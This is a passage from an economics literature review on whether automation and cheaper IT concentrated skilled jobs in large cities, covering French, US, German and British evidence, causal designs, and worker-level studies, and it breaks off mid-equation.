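Large cities lost more middle-paid jobs than small cities, mainly because they lost more of the better-paid jobs in that group, such as those of supervisors, skilled factory workers and mid-level professionals. In cities of more than 500,000 people, the upper half of the middle group fell by 13 points and the lower half by 5. In cities of 50,000 to 100,000, the upper half fell by 7 points and the lower half by 4.

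The share of high-paid jobs in the large cities rose by 12 points, almost as much as the share of upper-middle jobs fell. This is consistent with Davis and colleagues' model, in which people who might once have become technicians become engineers or managers, but the records can't confirm it because they don't follow individuals. French job categories reflect workers' status as well as their tasks, so if Paris firms gave managerial rank to staff whose work stayed the same, those jobs would be counted as high-paid instead of middle-paid.

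### The dispute over initial exposure

Researchers often use a place's early share of routine jobs to estimate how much automation will affect it. They assume, as in Autor and Dorn's model, that the places with the most routine jobs will lose the most.

Davis and colleagues found that the assumption holds for some jobs but not others. The four middle-paid occupations most exposed to automation and offshoring (supervisors, office workers, and skilled and unskilled factory workers) fell most in the cities where they had been most common, whereas middle-paid jobs as a whole fell most where they had been least common.

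Both results can be true at the same time, as the next table illustrates. Its totals are the French figures for Paris and the smallest cities, but the division into two kinds of job is invented.

| | Paris | Smallest cities |
|---|---|---|
| Most routine and offshorable jobs | 30% → 21% | 45% → 34% |
| Other middle-paid jobs | 35% → 24% | 34% → 33% |
| All middle-paid jobs | 65% → 45% | 79% → 67% |

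In this example, the smallest cities lose more of the most routine jobs than Paris does, 11 points compared with 9. Paris loses more middle-paid jobs overall because it also loses many other middle-paid jobs. Whether the smallest cities or Paris appear hardest hit therefore depends on whether a researcher counts only the most routine jobs or all middle-paid jobs.

Mid-level professionals, a group that includes translators and graphic designers, fell from 12.3 to 7.6 per cent of French private employment, although they rank only 13th out of 18 occupations for routine tasks. Davis and colleagues suggest that a job that is hard to automate may still disappear once a firm automates the work it supports or moves that work abroad. The routine-task scores may also be wrong for these workers, since the economists had to convert them from an international classification into broad French categories.

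The boundaries of the middle-paid group are also open to question. Davis and colleagues based them partly on which occupations had shrunk nationally, so the group was almost certain to shrink in France as a whole. That choice did not guarantee that it would shrink most in Paris, and the pattern held when they moved borderline occupations into other groups. The pattern is loose, though, with a rank correlation of only −0.28 between population and the change in the middle-paid share across the 117 cities.

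### Dense and sparse places in the United States

In *Work of the Past, Work of the Future*, Autor (2019) used US census data from 1970 to 2015 for 722 commuting zones, which are local labour markets that together cover the mainland United States, including rural areas. Autor ranked the zones by population density instead of population, though the densest zones generally contain large cities.

In 1970, the share of employment in professional, technical and managerial jobs was about 5 percentage points higher in the densest zones than in the sparsest. By 2015, the difference was about 15 points. The share in clerical, sales and production jobs, which Autor calls middle-skill, was about 15 points higher in the densest zones in 1970, but by 2015 it was lower there than in the sparsest. Low-skill jobs, such as cleaning, driving and construction, remained much less common in dense places.

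Because of this reversal, initial exposure can explain part of the US change but not all of it. Suppose middle-skill jobs make up 45 per cent of employment in a dense place and 30 per cent in a sparse one, and both lose 40 per cent of that share. The shares fall to 27 and 18 per cent, so the gap shrinks but the dense place still has the larger share. The ranking reverses only if dense places lose a larger proportion of these jobs than sparse ones.

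Dense places also became much more educated than sparse ones. The share of working-age adults with a four-year degree was about 5 points higher in the densest zones than in the sparsest in 1970, 15 points higher in 1990 and 25 points higher in 2015. The gap in the share with any college education, with or without a four-year degree, grew only from about 5 to 10 points, so the concentration was mainly of people with four-year degrees.

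The mix of jobs held by college-educated people changed little. Nationally, the share of college-educated people in high-skill jobs rose only from 57 to 61 per cent between 1980 and 2016, and in dense places it hardly rose at all. Dense places gained high-skill jobs mostly because they gained educated residents. Census totals do not show whether the jobs attracted the residents or employers came for the residents.

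Work changed much more for people with a high-school education or less. In 1970, those in the densest zones were about 25 percentage points more likely to hold a middle-skill job than those in the sparsest. By 2015, they were several points less likely to hold one. Workers in the densest zones had moved mostly into services, transport and labouring. Throughout the period, density made little difference to less-educated workers' chance of holding a high-skill job.

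### The urban pay premium

Workers without degrees once earned considerably more in dense places. Autor measured this premium separately for each level of education with the equation

ln w = a + b ln D

where w is the average hourly wage and D is population density. As with a scaling exponent, wages are 10^b times as high in a place ten times as dense. The table converts Autor's estimates of b in this way.

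| Education | 1970 | 1990 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 21% | 16% | 4% |
| High-school diploma only | 17% | 19% | 7% |
| Some college | 20% | 23% | 12% |
| Four-year degree | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Postgraduate | 19% | 21% | 22% |

In 1970 the urban wage premium was much the same at every level of education. By 2015 people with degrees had kept theirs, while people with only a high-school diploma had lost nearly two thirds of the premium they had in 1990. The decline was visible before the 2008 recession and appears among men and women, and among younger and older workers.

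In a 2020 sequel, *The Faltering Escalator of Urban Opportunity*, Autor counted everyone without a four-year degree as non-college and compared the densest quarter of the labour market with the sparsest. The non-college premium was about 35 per cent in 1980, 50 per cent in 1990 and 25 per cent in 2015. It fell less after 1990 than the premium for high-school graduates because the non-college group includes people with some college, who lost less. The premium for college graduates rose from about 40 per cent in 1980 to 55 per cent in 2015.

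None of these figures is adjusted for the cost of living, which rose fastest in some of the most successful cities. Autor adjusted wages for local prices in eight large metropolitan areas and found that the real wages of non-college workers fell between 1980 and 2015 in all of them except Houston and Atlanta.

Among non-college workers, the urban wage premium barely fell for white workers but fell by 5 to 7 points for Hispanic workers and 12 to 16 points for Black workers. In general, the groups that shifted most toward lower-paid jobs in cities had the largest relative falls in pay. Autor describes these data as correlational, and a third factor such as discrimination or weaker schools could affect both jobs and pay.

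In a separate calculation of how much the change in jobs could matter, Autor held pay for each kind of job and place at its 1970 level and changed only how many people did each job and where. This reproduced the whole fall in real pay among people with a high-school education or less. The calculation is an accounting exercise, because in reality pay would respond as people moved between jobs. Autor calls the link between lost middle-skill jobs and lower pay "a circumstantial case".

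### Connected tasks and city employment

These studies describe the mix of jobs in cities. In *Cities, Tasks and Skills*, Kok and ter Weel (2014) also asked whether a city's mix of tasks in 1990 predicted its employment growth over the next two decades. They argued that better communications let firms move some tasks away from expensive cities, but that other tasks still depend on people being near one another, so cities with more of these tasks should have grown faster.

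To measure this, they took O*NET ratings for 41 tasks and worked out each task's share of employment in 168 US cities. A task's connectivity is the sum of its correlations with the other 40:

tc_t = Σ corr(E_t, E_s), for every other task s

Here E_t is the share of task t in each city. Advising other people has high connectivity, because it tends to be common in the same cities as many other tasks. Moving objects and repairing machinery have low connectivity. A city's score is the average connectivity of its tasks, weighted by their shares.

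Kok and ter Weel found that, among cities of similar initial size, employment grew faster in those with a higher score. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with employment growth that was faster by 30 to 45 per cent of a standard deviation. The relationship held for both high-skilled and low-skilled workers but was stronger for the high-skilled.

That seems to favour large cities, which had the highest scores. But the correlation between a city's score and the logarithm of its employment was 0.88, so their effects are hard to separate. In a regression with only those two variables, a correlation that high would roughly double the margin of error on each coefficient. Initial size had a negative coefficient, which offsets some or all of the advantage large cities get from their tasks. Adding connectivity to a regression that already included city size, education, housing costs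 and climate raised the share of variation explained only from 41.8 to 43.2 per cent.

Two of the study's null results are more relevant to the claim that automation made cities grow. Neither a city's initial reliance on routine tasks nor the importance of computers in its jobs significantly predicted employment growth once the regression included connectivity and the other controls. One would expect at least one of them to predict growth if automation had made cities grow by replacing routine work and helping computer users. However, the measures are indirect, because they come from national descriptions of occupations and don't record how many computers each city's firms bought.

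### The largest cities in Germany and Britain

European records show that the US pattern is not universal. *Polarised upgrading* (Oesch, Morris and Westenberger, 2025) compares the ten largest cities in Germany with the ten largest in England and Wales from the early 1990s to 2021. It sorts workers into five classes: managers and professionals; technicians and associate professionals; office clerks; production workers; and service and sales workers.

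London changed the most. Its number of managers and professionals rose by 133 per cent, compared with 57 per cent in Birmingham and 59 per cent in Newcastle and Sheffield. Managers, professionals, technicians and associate professionals together rose from 42 to 68 per cent of London's workers, and from 36 to 49 per cent of workers in England and Wales as a whole, including London. London's lead therefore grew from 6 to 19 percentage points, and the ratio between the shares rose from 1.17 to 1.39.

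An effect of city size is much harder to see outside London. In 2021, managers and professionals made up 27 per cent of workers in England and Wales, but less than a quarter in Birmingham, Liverpool, Newcastle and Sheffield. These are all large cities by British standards, but their industrial history seems to matter more than their population. In Germany, by contrast, large cities as a group had a clearly higher share of professional and technical work than the country as a whole.

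Professional jobs grew strongly in every city that Oesch and colleagues studied, including Leipzig and Dortmund, which were relatively poor in the 1990s. They reject the idea that only a few winning cities gained such jobs. But a gap can widen even when these jobs grow everywhere, and London's figures show a widening gap. The study can compare large cities with national averages but not with small towns, for which it has no separate figures.

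The largest cities did not polarize the most. In London, service and sales jobs grew only about as fast as total employment, so their share did not rise. The share rose by 4 to 6 percentage points in Birmingham, Nottingham and Sheffield. It fell by 2 points in Berlin and Munich, where most new jobs were for professionals and managers.

Comparisons between the two countries need some care. The German data count people where they work and leave out civil servants and the self-employed. The British data include both groups and count people where they live, so a banker who commutes to London from another town does not appear in London's figures.

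### Concentration or a split

In most of these records, skilled work became more concentrated in at least some large cities. In some countries but not others, jobs in those cities also split into high-paid and low-paid work.

In Paris, the share of jobs outside the middle-paid group rose from 35 to 55 per cent, and most of that rise was in high-paid work. In the smallest French cities, the share rose from 21 to 33 per cent, mostly in low-paid work. In dense US places, more residents had degrees and professional jobs, while those without degrees moved from offices and factories into services. Because the graduate group was growing, the total share of low-skill jobs hardly changed, and a count of jobs that ignored education would have missed the losses among people without degrees. Berlin and Munich had strong growth in skilled work, with little sign of a split between high-paid and low-paid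 jobs.

One explanation for a split is that skilled workers create low-paid jobs by buying more services. Fabio Cerina and three other economists propose this for large US cities, according to Aix-Marseille School of Economics' *America's major cities* (2024). In their account, technology makes highly skilled people more productive, so they work more and pay others to do more of their household tasks. This explanation doesn't fit the European figures well as a general rule. Low-paid work gained a larger share of employment in the smallest French cities than in Paris, and in Birmingham than in London, even though Paris and London gained far more high-paid workers. High rents may have pushed some service workers out of the largest cities, which would hide part of the effect.

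### What the timing can and cannot show

The strongest timing evidence for automation's role comes from clerical work. In 1970, Americans with a high-school education or less were over 15 percentage points more likely to do office work in the densest zones than in the sparsest. Autor found that this gap hardly changed during the 1970s, then narrowed steeply from the 1980s as computers spread through offices, and had almost disappeared by 2015.

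Office computers explain the timing less well for high-skill jobs. The share of these jobs was about 5 percentage points higher in dense places in 1970, about 10 points higher in 1980 and about 15 points higher in 2015, so roughly half of the widening came before 1980. The figures are approximate, and the census changed its job categories between 1970 and 1980, which may exaggerate the early rise. Even so, office computers cannot have started the trend, because they spread mainly after 1980.

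Trade is hardest to rule out as a cause of job losses in factory work. In a 2019 column, Autor attributed the loss of middle-skill urban jobs to automation and, to a lesser degree, international trade, but job counts alone are not enough to measure the effect of each. The French figures suggest that the balance may differ by country. Office workers have the most routine jobs of the 18 French occupations, yet their share of private employment fell only slightly, from 11.8 to 11.2 per cent. The share of unskilled factory workers, whose jobs are the easiest to move abroad, fell by almost half, from 10.9 to 5.7 per cent. Robots may have replaced some of them, but separating the effect of robots from that of imports requires other data.

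More people went to university over the same period, and many graduates live in large cities, so the skilled share there could have risen without any new technology. But if only the supply of graduates had grown, their pay advantage in dense places should have shrunk, and it held steady or rose. Employers there must have wanted more graduates too, though not necessarily because of automation, since growth in finance or law would have had the same effect.

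Migration could also change a city's job mix. The share of immigrants rose faster in dense US places than in sparse ones, and immigrants are more likely than other Americans to have either very little education or a postgraduate degree. Autor therefore looked separately at people born in the United States. Those without a college education had also moved from middle-skill to low-skill jobs, and the change was again larger in dense places, so immigration is unlikely to be the main explanation. This does not rule out an effect from Americans moving within the country.

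Differences between countries are another reason for caution. Employers in Germany and Britain could buy similar office software, but between the early 1990s and 2021 the number of clerks rose by 5 per cent in Germany and fell by 15 per cent in England and Wales. Clerks' share of total employment fell by about an eighth in Germany and a third in England and Wales. Different job definitions may explain some of the difference, but German employers may also have bought less software or kept clerks on to do other work.

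## Studies that measure the technology and try to isolate its effect

Economists cannot tell from job records alone whether German employers kept more of their clerks because they bought less office software. With data on computers, software budgets or robots, they can check where firms bought the technology and what happened to jobs there. But the places that bought more of it also differed in other ways, any of which might explain their job mix.

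### Rival explanations

At least six other explanations could account for a link between technology and skilled work in large cities:

- Offshoring and imports: a firm may move its billing work abroad, or lose orders to foreign factories, in the same years that it buys software.
- The initial supply of graduates: a city with good universities may keep gaining graduates whatever its firms spend on computers.
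- Industry mix: banks computerised early and also hired many analysts, so a banking city would have more of both than a steel city.
- Housing costs: high rents can drive clerks out of a city even if no software replaces them.
- Amenities: graduates may move to a city for its coast or its restaurants, and technology firms may follow them.
- Reverse causation: firms may buy computers because the local workforce is already skilled enough to use them.

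Researchers can control for a confounder they have measured by comparing cities where it is similar. Comparing workplaces of the same firm, or the same city before and after computers spread, removes the effect of anything about the firm or city that stayed constant. An instrumental variable can also address unmeasured confounders, but researchers can never fully test the assumption that the instrument affects jobs only through the technology.

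In the rent model, high housing costs lead firms to automate, so controlling for rent may remove the effect under study. Eeckhout and colleagues therefore made local prices their main variable and controlled for the other explanations.

### Where firms spend most on IT

The study's technology data come from a commercial survey of IT budgets at more than 200,000 US workplaces in 2015, which covers over half of the workforce in the average metropolitan area. The study adjusts for each workplace's size and detailed industry, so that a city full of banks does not seem technology-intensive merely because banks are. It then compares IT spending per worker across 217 metropolitan areas with a local price index in which only housing costs vary between cities. The index uses prices from 1980, which IT spending in 2015 could not have affected.

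Firms spent 3.67 per cent more on IT per worker, or about $107 a year, in cities where the 1980 price level was one standard deviation (about 21 per cent) higher. The comparison holds constant the city's industries, climate, distance from the coast and ease of building. The result hardly changed when Eeckhout and colleagues also controlled for the city's initial supply of graduates, its share of routine cognitive jobs and how easily firms could move its jobs abroad.

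They also compared workplaces within the same firm. For the same difference in prices, workplaces in expensive cities spent 2.22 per cent more per worker on technology than those in cheap ones. This comparison accounts for each workplace's size and revenue and whether it is the firm's headquarters. Neither a firm's overall tendency to spend on technology nor the location of its head office can therefore explain the whole pattern.

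However, IT spending per worker can rise without any automation. Suppose a workplace has ten clerks who each use $1,000 of IT a year and ten engineers who each use $5,000, for an average of $3,000. If the firm moves five of the clerks to a cheaper city, the average at the original workplace rises to $3,667, although the firm has bought no new software. The budgets are for 2015, when many clerical jobs had already gone, so they cannot be used to tell whether IT spending per worker rose before or after those jobs went.

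A narrower measure, the share of workplaces that have adopted enterprise resource planning software, avoids part of this problem. This software combines tasks such as accounting, personnel and supply management in one system, and firms often buy it to reduce clerical work. Eeckhout and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern with this measure. The adoption data cover no more than about a fifth of workers.

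Firm size may also help explain high IT spending in large cities. Eckert and colleagues used a 2013 census survey of 45,000 firms to study business services, a sector that includes finance, software, law and consulting. Their estimates imply that business services firms spend about $560 more per worker on IT where population density is twice as high, compared with only about $110 more in other sectors. Much of the difference disappears once they allow for firm size, because large firms spend more per worker and dense cities have larger business services firms. The same-firm comparison suggests that local prices still matter after allowing for size.

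### Skilled cities computerised first

Reverse causation is a serious possibility, and the best evidence for it comes from the years when personal computers were spreading. Beaudry, Doms and Lewis (2010), in *Should the PC be Considered a Technological Revolution?*, used about 160,000 survey responses from workplaces to measure PCs per worker in 217 US metropolitan areas. In 1990 the median area had one PC for every six workers, and by 2000 it had one for every two. After adjusting for industry and workplace size, they found that San Francisco had 12 more PCs per 100 workers than Scranton, Pennsylvania, in 1990 and 16 more in 2000.

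In their model, a firm can keep its old way of working or switch to one that uses PCs and needs a larger proportion of graduates. Switching becomes profitable first where graduates are plentiful and therefore cheap relative to other workers. The table gives an invented example in which both methods produce the same output.

| Yearly cost | City with many graduates | City with few graduates |
|---|---|---|
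| One graduate | 40,000 | 48,000 |
| One other worker | 30,000 | 26,000 |
| Old method (2 graduates, 8 others) | 320,000 | 304,000 |
| PC method (4 graduates, 4 others), before paying for PCs | 280,000 | 296,000 |
| Firms switch when PCs cost less than | 40,000 | 8,000 |

As PCs get cheaper, firms in a city with many graduates switch to them long before firms in a city with fewer. A researcher who compared the two cities during that gap would find more computers in the city with more graduates and might conclude that computers had attracted them, even though the graduates were there first.

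To test the model, Beaudry and colleagues estimated equations of the form

ΔY = γ₀ + γ₁ ln(S/U) + ε

where S/U is a city's ratio of graduates to other workers in 1980, counting people with some college as half a graduate. ΔY is a later change, either in PC use or in the pay advantage of graduates, and ε stands for everything else. The estimate of γ₁ would be misleading if some unmeasured trait, such as a good climate for business, both attracted graduates before 1980 and encouraged firms to buy PCs afterwards.

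They therefore used two instruments for the 1980 ratio: the share of graduates in 1940, before even experimental electronic computers existed, and school enrolment among teenagers in 1880. Cities that were more educated in those years were still more educated in 1980, but people had not moved to them in 1940 because they expected the PC. The instruments deal well with reverse causation, where graduates move to places because demand for them is about to rise, but less well with lasting traits, since a city that was enterprising in 1880 may still have been enterprising a century later.

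With these instruments, Beaudry and colleagues found that firms adopted PCs most intensively where graduates were abundant and cheap to hire. In both 1940 and 1980, graduates had a smaller pay advantage in cities that had more of them. By 2000 that relationship had faded, because the advantage had risen most in the cities with the most graduates. The change came only when PCs spread, so a long-standing difference between the cities is a less likely cause. The movements of people and industries gave little support to another possible explanation, that a rise in trade and migration between cities had evened out graduates' pay.

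These results are evidence about cause, but mainly about how skill affected the use of technology. Any study that compares computer use with later growth in skilled work therefore has to control for how skilled each city was at the start. Eeckhout and colleagues do this, and in their 2015 data the initial supply of graduates no longer predicts IT spending once the regression includes local prices. This is compatible with the earlier results, because in the PC model skilled cities have an advantage only until computers become cheap enough for firms everywhere to use, as they were by 2015.

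### Which places lost routine jobs

High local prices predicted a greater loss of clerical work as well as higher IT spending. Eeckhout and colleagues found that the share of routine cognitive jobs fell by 0.8 percentage points more between 1990 and 2015 in cities where the 1980 price level was one standard deviation higher. The fall was about 4.5 points larger in the most expensive cities than in the cheapest. These differences are substantial, because routine cognitive jobs made up only 23 per cent of employment in the average city by 2015.

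Controlling for the initial supply of graduates reduced the figure from 0.8 to 0.6 points. Cities with more graduates in 1980 also lost more routine cognitive jobs, regardless of their prices. A score for how easily firms could move a city's jobs abroad made no significant difference. This is only modest evidence against offshoring, because the score describes which jobs could move, not which did. Eeckhout and colleagues accept that automation and offshoring may have happened together.

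These regressions relate local prices to IT spending and, separately, to job losses. They do not relate a city's IT spending directly to its job losses, so they cannot rule out that firms in expensive cities spent more on software and, for unrelated reasons, moved clerical work to cheaper places.

Autor and Dorn (2012), in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs*, the working-paper version of their 2013 article, started from routine work instead of prices. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones and measured the share of each zone's workers in routine-intensive occupations. Their model predicts the largest changes in the zones with the highest share, but a zone's share in 1980 might have been high because of a temporary boom in manufacturing or office work that would have ended with or without computers.

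Their instrument replaces the actual share with one predicted from the industries a zone had in 1950:

predicted routine share = Σ E_i × R_i

Here E_i is the share of the zone's workers who were in industry i in 1950, and R_i is the share of that industry's jobs that were routine in other states at the time. For example, suppose 60 per cent of insurance jobs and 10 per cent of farm jobs were routine. A zone with half its workers in each industry gets a predicted share of 35 per cent, while a zone with a tenth in insurance and the rest in farming gets 15 per cent. Any later difference between the two zones is due to the industries they had three decades before the PC, not to temporary conditions in 1980.

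Autor and Dorn found that zones with more routine work adopted more computers and moved more of their less educated workers into service jobs such as cleaning, catering and home care. In these zones, pay rose at both the top and the bottom relative to the middle, and more skilled workers arrived. Nationally, the share of working hours in these service jobs grew by about 30 per cent between 1980 and 2005, after being flat or falling for decades. Routine work still predicted the growth of service jobs after they accounted for offshoring and several other explanations.

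The estimates show an effect of computers only if the industries of 1950 influenced later jobs through routine work alone. This assumption is open to doubt, because a zone with many factories in 1950 was more exposed to later imports, and an insurance centre was well placed to gain from the growth of finance. The results also concern places with a lot of routine work, which are not always large.

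The evidence on whether the initial share of routine work predicts later losses is mixed in the United States, as it is in France. Across the 217 metropolitan areas that Eeckhout and colleagues studied, the 1980 share of routine cognitive jobs predicted neither IT spending in 2015 nor the later loss of such jobs. This does not strictly conflict with Autor and Dorn's result, because they also count routine manual jobs and include rural areas. But a finding about routine work in general cannot be assumed to apply to clerks in large cities.

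### Which places gained skilled jobs

Eeckhout and colleagues simulated the fall in IT prices from 1990 to 2015 to estimate how much of the change in the mix of jobs was due to technology. The table compares the simulated changes with the actual ones. Expensive cities are those with the highest rents in 1980, and cheap cities are those with the lowest. Each group has about a third of the population.

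| Change in share of jobs, in points | Nationally, actual | Nationally, cheaper IT alone | Expensive minus cheap cities, actual | Expensive minus cheap cities, cheaper IT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine cognitive | +10.0 | +2.7 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Routine cognitive | −5.8 | −1.6 | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| Routine manual | −7.6 | −0.5 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Nonroutine manual | +3.3 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.5 |

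Cheaper IT accounts for about 28 per cent of the national shift from routine to nonroutine cognitive jobs, and about 28 per cent of the extra loss of routine cognitive jobs in expensive cities. It explains almost none of the fall in routine manual work, which robots and imports more likely caused.

The figures for nonroutine cognitive work, which includes management, engineering and teaching, give less support to the claim that the gap widened. The share of these jobs rose by almost the same amount in expensive and cheap cities, so the lead of the expensive ones grew by only 0.1 points in 25 years. Expensive cities lost more clerical jobs, but cheap cities lost more factory jobs, so the professional share could grow by a similar amount in both. If cheaper IT did add 1.1 points to the lead, other changes offset nearly all of it.

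Eeckhout and colleagues found a much smaller change than Autor, who found that the gap in high-skill jobs between the densest and sparsest US labour markets grew by about 5 points between 1980 and 2015. Autor's comparison starts earlier and includes rural areas, whereas Eeckhout and colleagues compare only metropolitan areas. Much of the divergence may therefore be between cities and the countryside, or between a few of the densest cities and everywhere else.

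The simulated 1.1 points also depend on how easily software replaces each kind of worker. Eeckhout and colleagues chose values for this that reproduce another economist's calibrated estimates of how national employment responds to IT prices, rather than estimating it from differences between cities. The simulation shows how large the effect would be if those values and the rest of the model are right, but it does not independently test whether software caused the change.

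In the PC model, the new technology raises graduates' pay most in cities that already have many graduates, so more move there. Beaudry and colleagues report mixed evidence for this movement from 1980 to 2000. Skilled workers became more concentrated in the most educated cities if only people with four-year degrees count as skilled, but not if people with shorter college courses count too. The result also depended on whether they used ratios or percentage points, and they did not pursue the question further.

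Counts of existing occupations may miss part of the change, because computers also created occupations such as database administrator and web designer. Berger and Frey, in *Technology Shocks and Urban Evolutions*, measured this new work by comparing successive official lists of job titles. They found 830 new titles by comparing the 1977 and 1991 editions of an occupational dictionary, and 840 by comparing the census lists for 1990 and 2000. They calculated the share of workers in each of 363 US cities who held jobs that had not existed at the start of the decade.

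In the 1970s, new work usually involved routine tasks, and cities with a lot of cognitive work added less new work than other cities. After 1980, when the number of computers in use rose from 3 million to 51 million in a decade, new work became mostly cognitive, and the same cities added more new work than others. Pottsville, Pennsylvania, a former coal and textile town, was among the fastest to add new kinds of work before 1980 and among the slowest afterwards. Champaign, Illinois, which had specialised early in cognitive work, changed in the opposite direction.

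The reversal is harder to explain by better universities or more ambitious residents than a steady difference would be, because those advantages should have put cities with cognitive work ahead in the 1970s too. Berger and Frey also found the pattern within broad occupational groups, and it held when they allowed for education, variety of industries and past reliance on manufacturing. However, they measured new job titles in each city, not computers. National surveys show that people in new jobs are more likely to use a computer, but the growth of finance or consulting after 1980 could also have created new titles in the same cities.

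### Which places grew

Berger and Frey come closest to testing the growth claim. After 1980, cities with a history of cognitive work had relative increases in population, wages and the share of residents with degrees. These increases are relative because they compare the change in these cities with the change elsewhere. For example, if cities with cognitive work grew by 5 per cent in the 1970s and 8 per cent in the 1980s, while others grew by 10 and then 9 per cent, the cities with cognitive work would have had a relative gain of four percentage points but still grown more slowly in both decades.

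The gain went to cities with a certain kind of work, not to large cities as such. According to Nextgov's *How the Computer Revolution Changed US Cities* (2016), the findings held after the researchers controlled for city size, graduates and the decline of manufacturing. Berger told the publication that having workers with abstract skills generally mattered more to a city's success than having professions that use those skills. If so, small cities with skilled workers could benefit from computers, while a large city without such workers might not. Kok and ter Weel's null results for routine work and computer use are a reason for caution.

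Eckert and colleagues also study growth in large cities, but their subject is wages. In 1980 the average wage in the densest tenth of the United States, which consists of New York and Chicago, was 32 per cent higher than in the sparsest tenth. By 2015 it was 71 per cent higher. They used records of nearly all private employers and found that almost all of the increase came from business services, where the wage gap between the densest and sparsest places rose from 40 to 117 per cent. Workplaces with more than about 100 employees accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the total increase.

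This breakdown weakens some of the rival explanations. If the cause were a general rise in demand for graduates, those in other sectors, who made up at least 70 per cent of the total throughout the period, should have gained too, but their wages grew no faster in dense places than in sparse ones. The growing share of graduates in dense places accounts for only about 30 per cent of the widening wage gap. Corporate headquarters employ too few people to have contributed much, so the separation of head offices from factories cannot be the main reason the gap widened.

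Business services grew from 20 to 26 per cent of US private employment between 1980 and 2015, but the share of the sector's jobs in the denser half of the country fell from 66 to 61 per cent. Over the same period, wages grew faster in dense cities than elsewhere. A researcher who measured skilled work by pay would therefore find strong concentration, even though the jobs became slightly more dispersed.

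To link the wage gap to technology, Eckert and colleagues built a model in which cheaper IT raises the profits of firms that use a lot of it. New firms then enter and bid up local wages until the extra profit has gone. In a simple version with only labour and IT, and leaving out effects that work through national demand, the result is

rise in wages (%) = (IT costs ÷ wage bill) × fall in IT price (%)

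If firms spend 10 per cent as much on IT as on wages in a dense city and 4 per cent as much in a sparse one, a 10 per cent fall in the price of IT raises wages by 1 per cent in the dense city and 0.4 per cent in the sparse one. This widens the wage gap between them. The calculation holds only for small price changes, so the study simulated the full fall in IT prices since 1980.

In an October 2025 revision, Eckert and colleagues attribute about 75 per cent of the increase in the link between wages and density to cheaper IT. In the 2024 version, they had attributed nearly all of it to cheaper IT, and the results depended heavily on two assumptions. When they assumed that firms were less able to replace workers with IT, in line with one published estimate, cheaper IT explained only about half of the increase. When they dropped the assumption that larger firms use more IT per worker, it explained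 less than a tenth.

The tendency of larger firms to use more IT comes from comparing different firms, which does not show that growing makes a firm use more IT. Well-managed firms may be both larger and quicker to buy software. An earlier version of the paper, *Skilled Scalable Services* (Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh, 2020), put more weight on large cities' existing advantages in four industries: information, finance, professional services and company management. That version also reproduced most of the change in wages, so a good fit to the wage data does not establish which mechanism is right.

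City populations change little in the simulation with cheaper IT, as in Eeckhout and colleagues' model. The two models have different mechanisms, but in both, technology causes sizeable changes in jobs or pay and almost no change in the relative size of cities.

Amenities could hide some of the effect on wages. In *Urban-Biased Structural Change*, a study of France, Wong, Novy and colleagues (2026) argue that as economies shift towards services, dense cities gain a wider variety of restaurants, shops and other local services. People then accept lower pay relative to housing costs to live there, which helps large service firms expand. If that is right, pay adjusted for housing costs understates how much better off residents of dense cities have become. Their explanation depends on faster productivity growth in services that firms can sell at a distance. Cheaper IT may have contributed to that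 growth, but they do not isolate its effect.

### Robots in manufacturing areas

The causal evidence is clearer for industrial robots than for office software, and it shows that robots reduced employment in the places that adopted them. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) studied US commuting zones after 1990. It estimated each zone's exposure to robots by combining the number of robots each industry had installed nationally with the zone's mix of industries. A zone that made cars, for example, had high exposure because carmakers installed many robots.

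US carmakers might have bought robots because of problems such as a shortage of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe as an instrument, since it reflects advances in robots rather than conditions in US towns. They also checked that the most affected zones were not already on a different path before 1990, and controlled for Chinese imports, offshoring and other kinds of technology. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

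Such losses can make a town's workforce look more skilled. Suppose a factory town has 100,000 jobs, of which 20,000 are high-skill, and robots eliminate 10,000 production jobs. The high-skill share rises from 20 to 22 per cent although the town has gained no skilled workers. If the share in a large service city stays at 30 per cent, the gap between them narrows even though the town has lost jobs relative to the city. Robots may therefore help large cities outgrow factory towns while narrowing the gap in high-skill shares, contrary to the claim that automation widens it. The effect does not follow city size closely, though, because some centres of car manufacturing, such as Detroit, are large.

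### Which estimates bear on cause

The table sets out what each design allows for and what kind of evidence it provides.

| Study | Main safeguards | What the estimates support |
|---|---|---|
| Beaudry and colleagues | Instruments from 1940 and 1880 | A causal effect of graduates on the use of PCs |
| Autor and Dorn | Instrument from 1950 industries | A causal effect of routine work on later job changes, if 1950 industries mattered in no other way |
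| Acemoglu and Restrepo | Instrument from European robots; checks on earlier trends | A causal effect of robots on local jobs and pay |
| Berger and Frey | Comparison before and after 1980; controls | Suggestive evidence that computers favoured cities with cognitive work |
| Eeckhout and colleagues | 1980 prices; controls; comparison within firms | An association of prices with IT and lost clerical jobs; the effect of IT itself comes from a model |
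| Eckert and colleagues | Breakdown by sector, firm size and education | An association of IT with wage growth in dense cities; the effect of IT itself comes from a model |

The three studies that use instruments provide the strongest causal evidence, but none estimates how technology changed the high-skill share of large cities compared with small ones. The models estimate that effect or something close to it, but they rely on assumptions about how firms respond to cheaper IT. The most direct figure for the widening claim is the 1.1 points that cheaper IT adds in Eeckhout and colleagues' simulation, compared with an actual change of 0.1. For the growth claim, the most direct figure is the relative population gain in cities with cognitive work, which is evidence about a city's skills more than its size.

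## Studies that follow individual workers between cities

Researchers in Spain, Sweden and France have used administrative records of individual careers to study whether large cities make people more skilled and harder to replace, or whether such people move there. City totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What a move can reveal

Suppose average pay is 30,000 in a small city and 40,000 in a large one. An engineer who earns 36,000 in the small city moves to the large one and earns 39,000. If everyone would gain the same 3,000 by moving, the remaining 7,000 of the gap comes from differences between the people in the two cities. Five years later the engineer earns 48,000, while similar engineers who stayed behind earn 42,000. The engineer's advantage has doubled to 6,000, which suggests that experience in the large city is worth more than experience in the small one. If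 the engineer then moves back and still earns 3,000 more than those who never left, that part of the gain does not depend on working in the large city.

One engineer may just have been lucky, so researchers pool many thousands of careers. De la Roca and Puga (2017), in *Learning by Working in Big Cities*, describe the pay w of worker i in city c with the equation

ln w = σ_c + μ_i + Σ δ_jc e_ij + other factors

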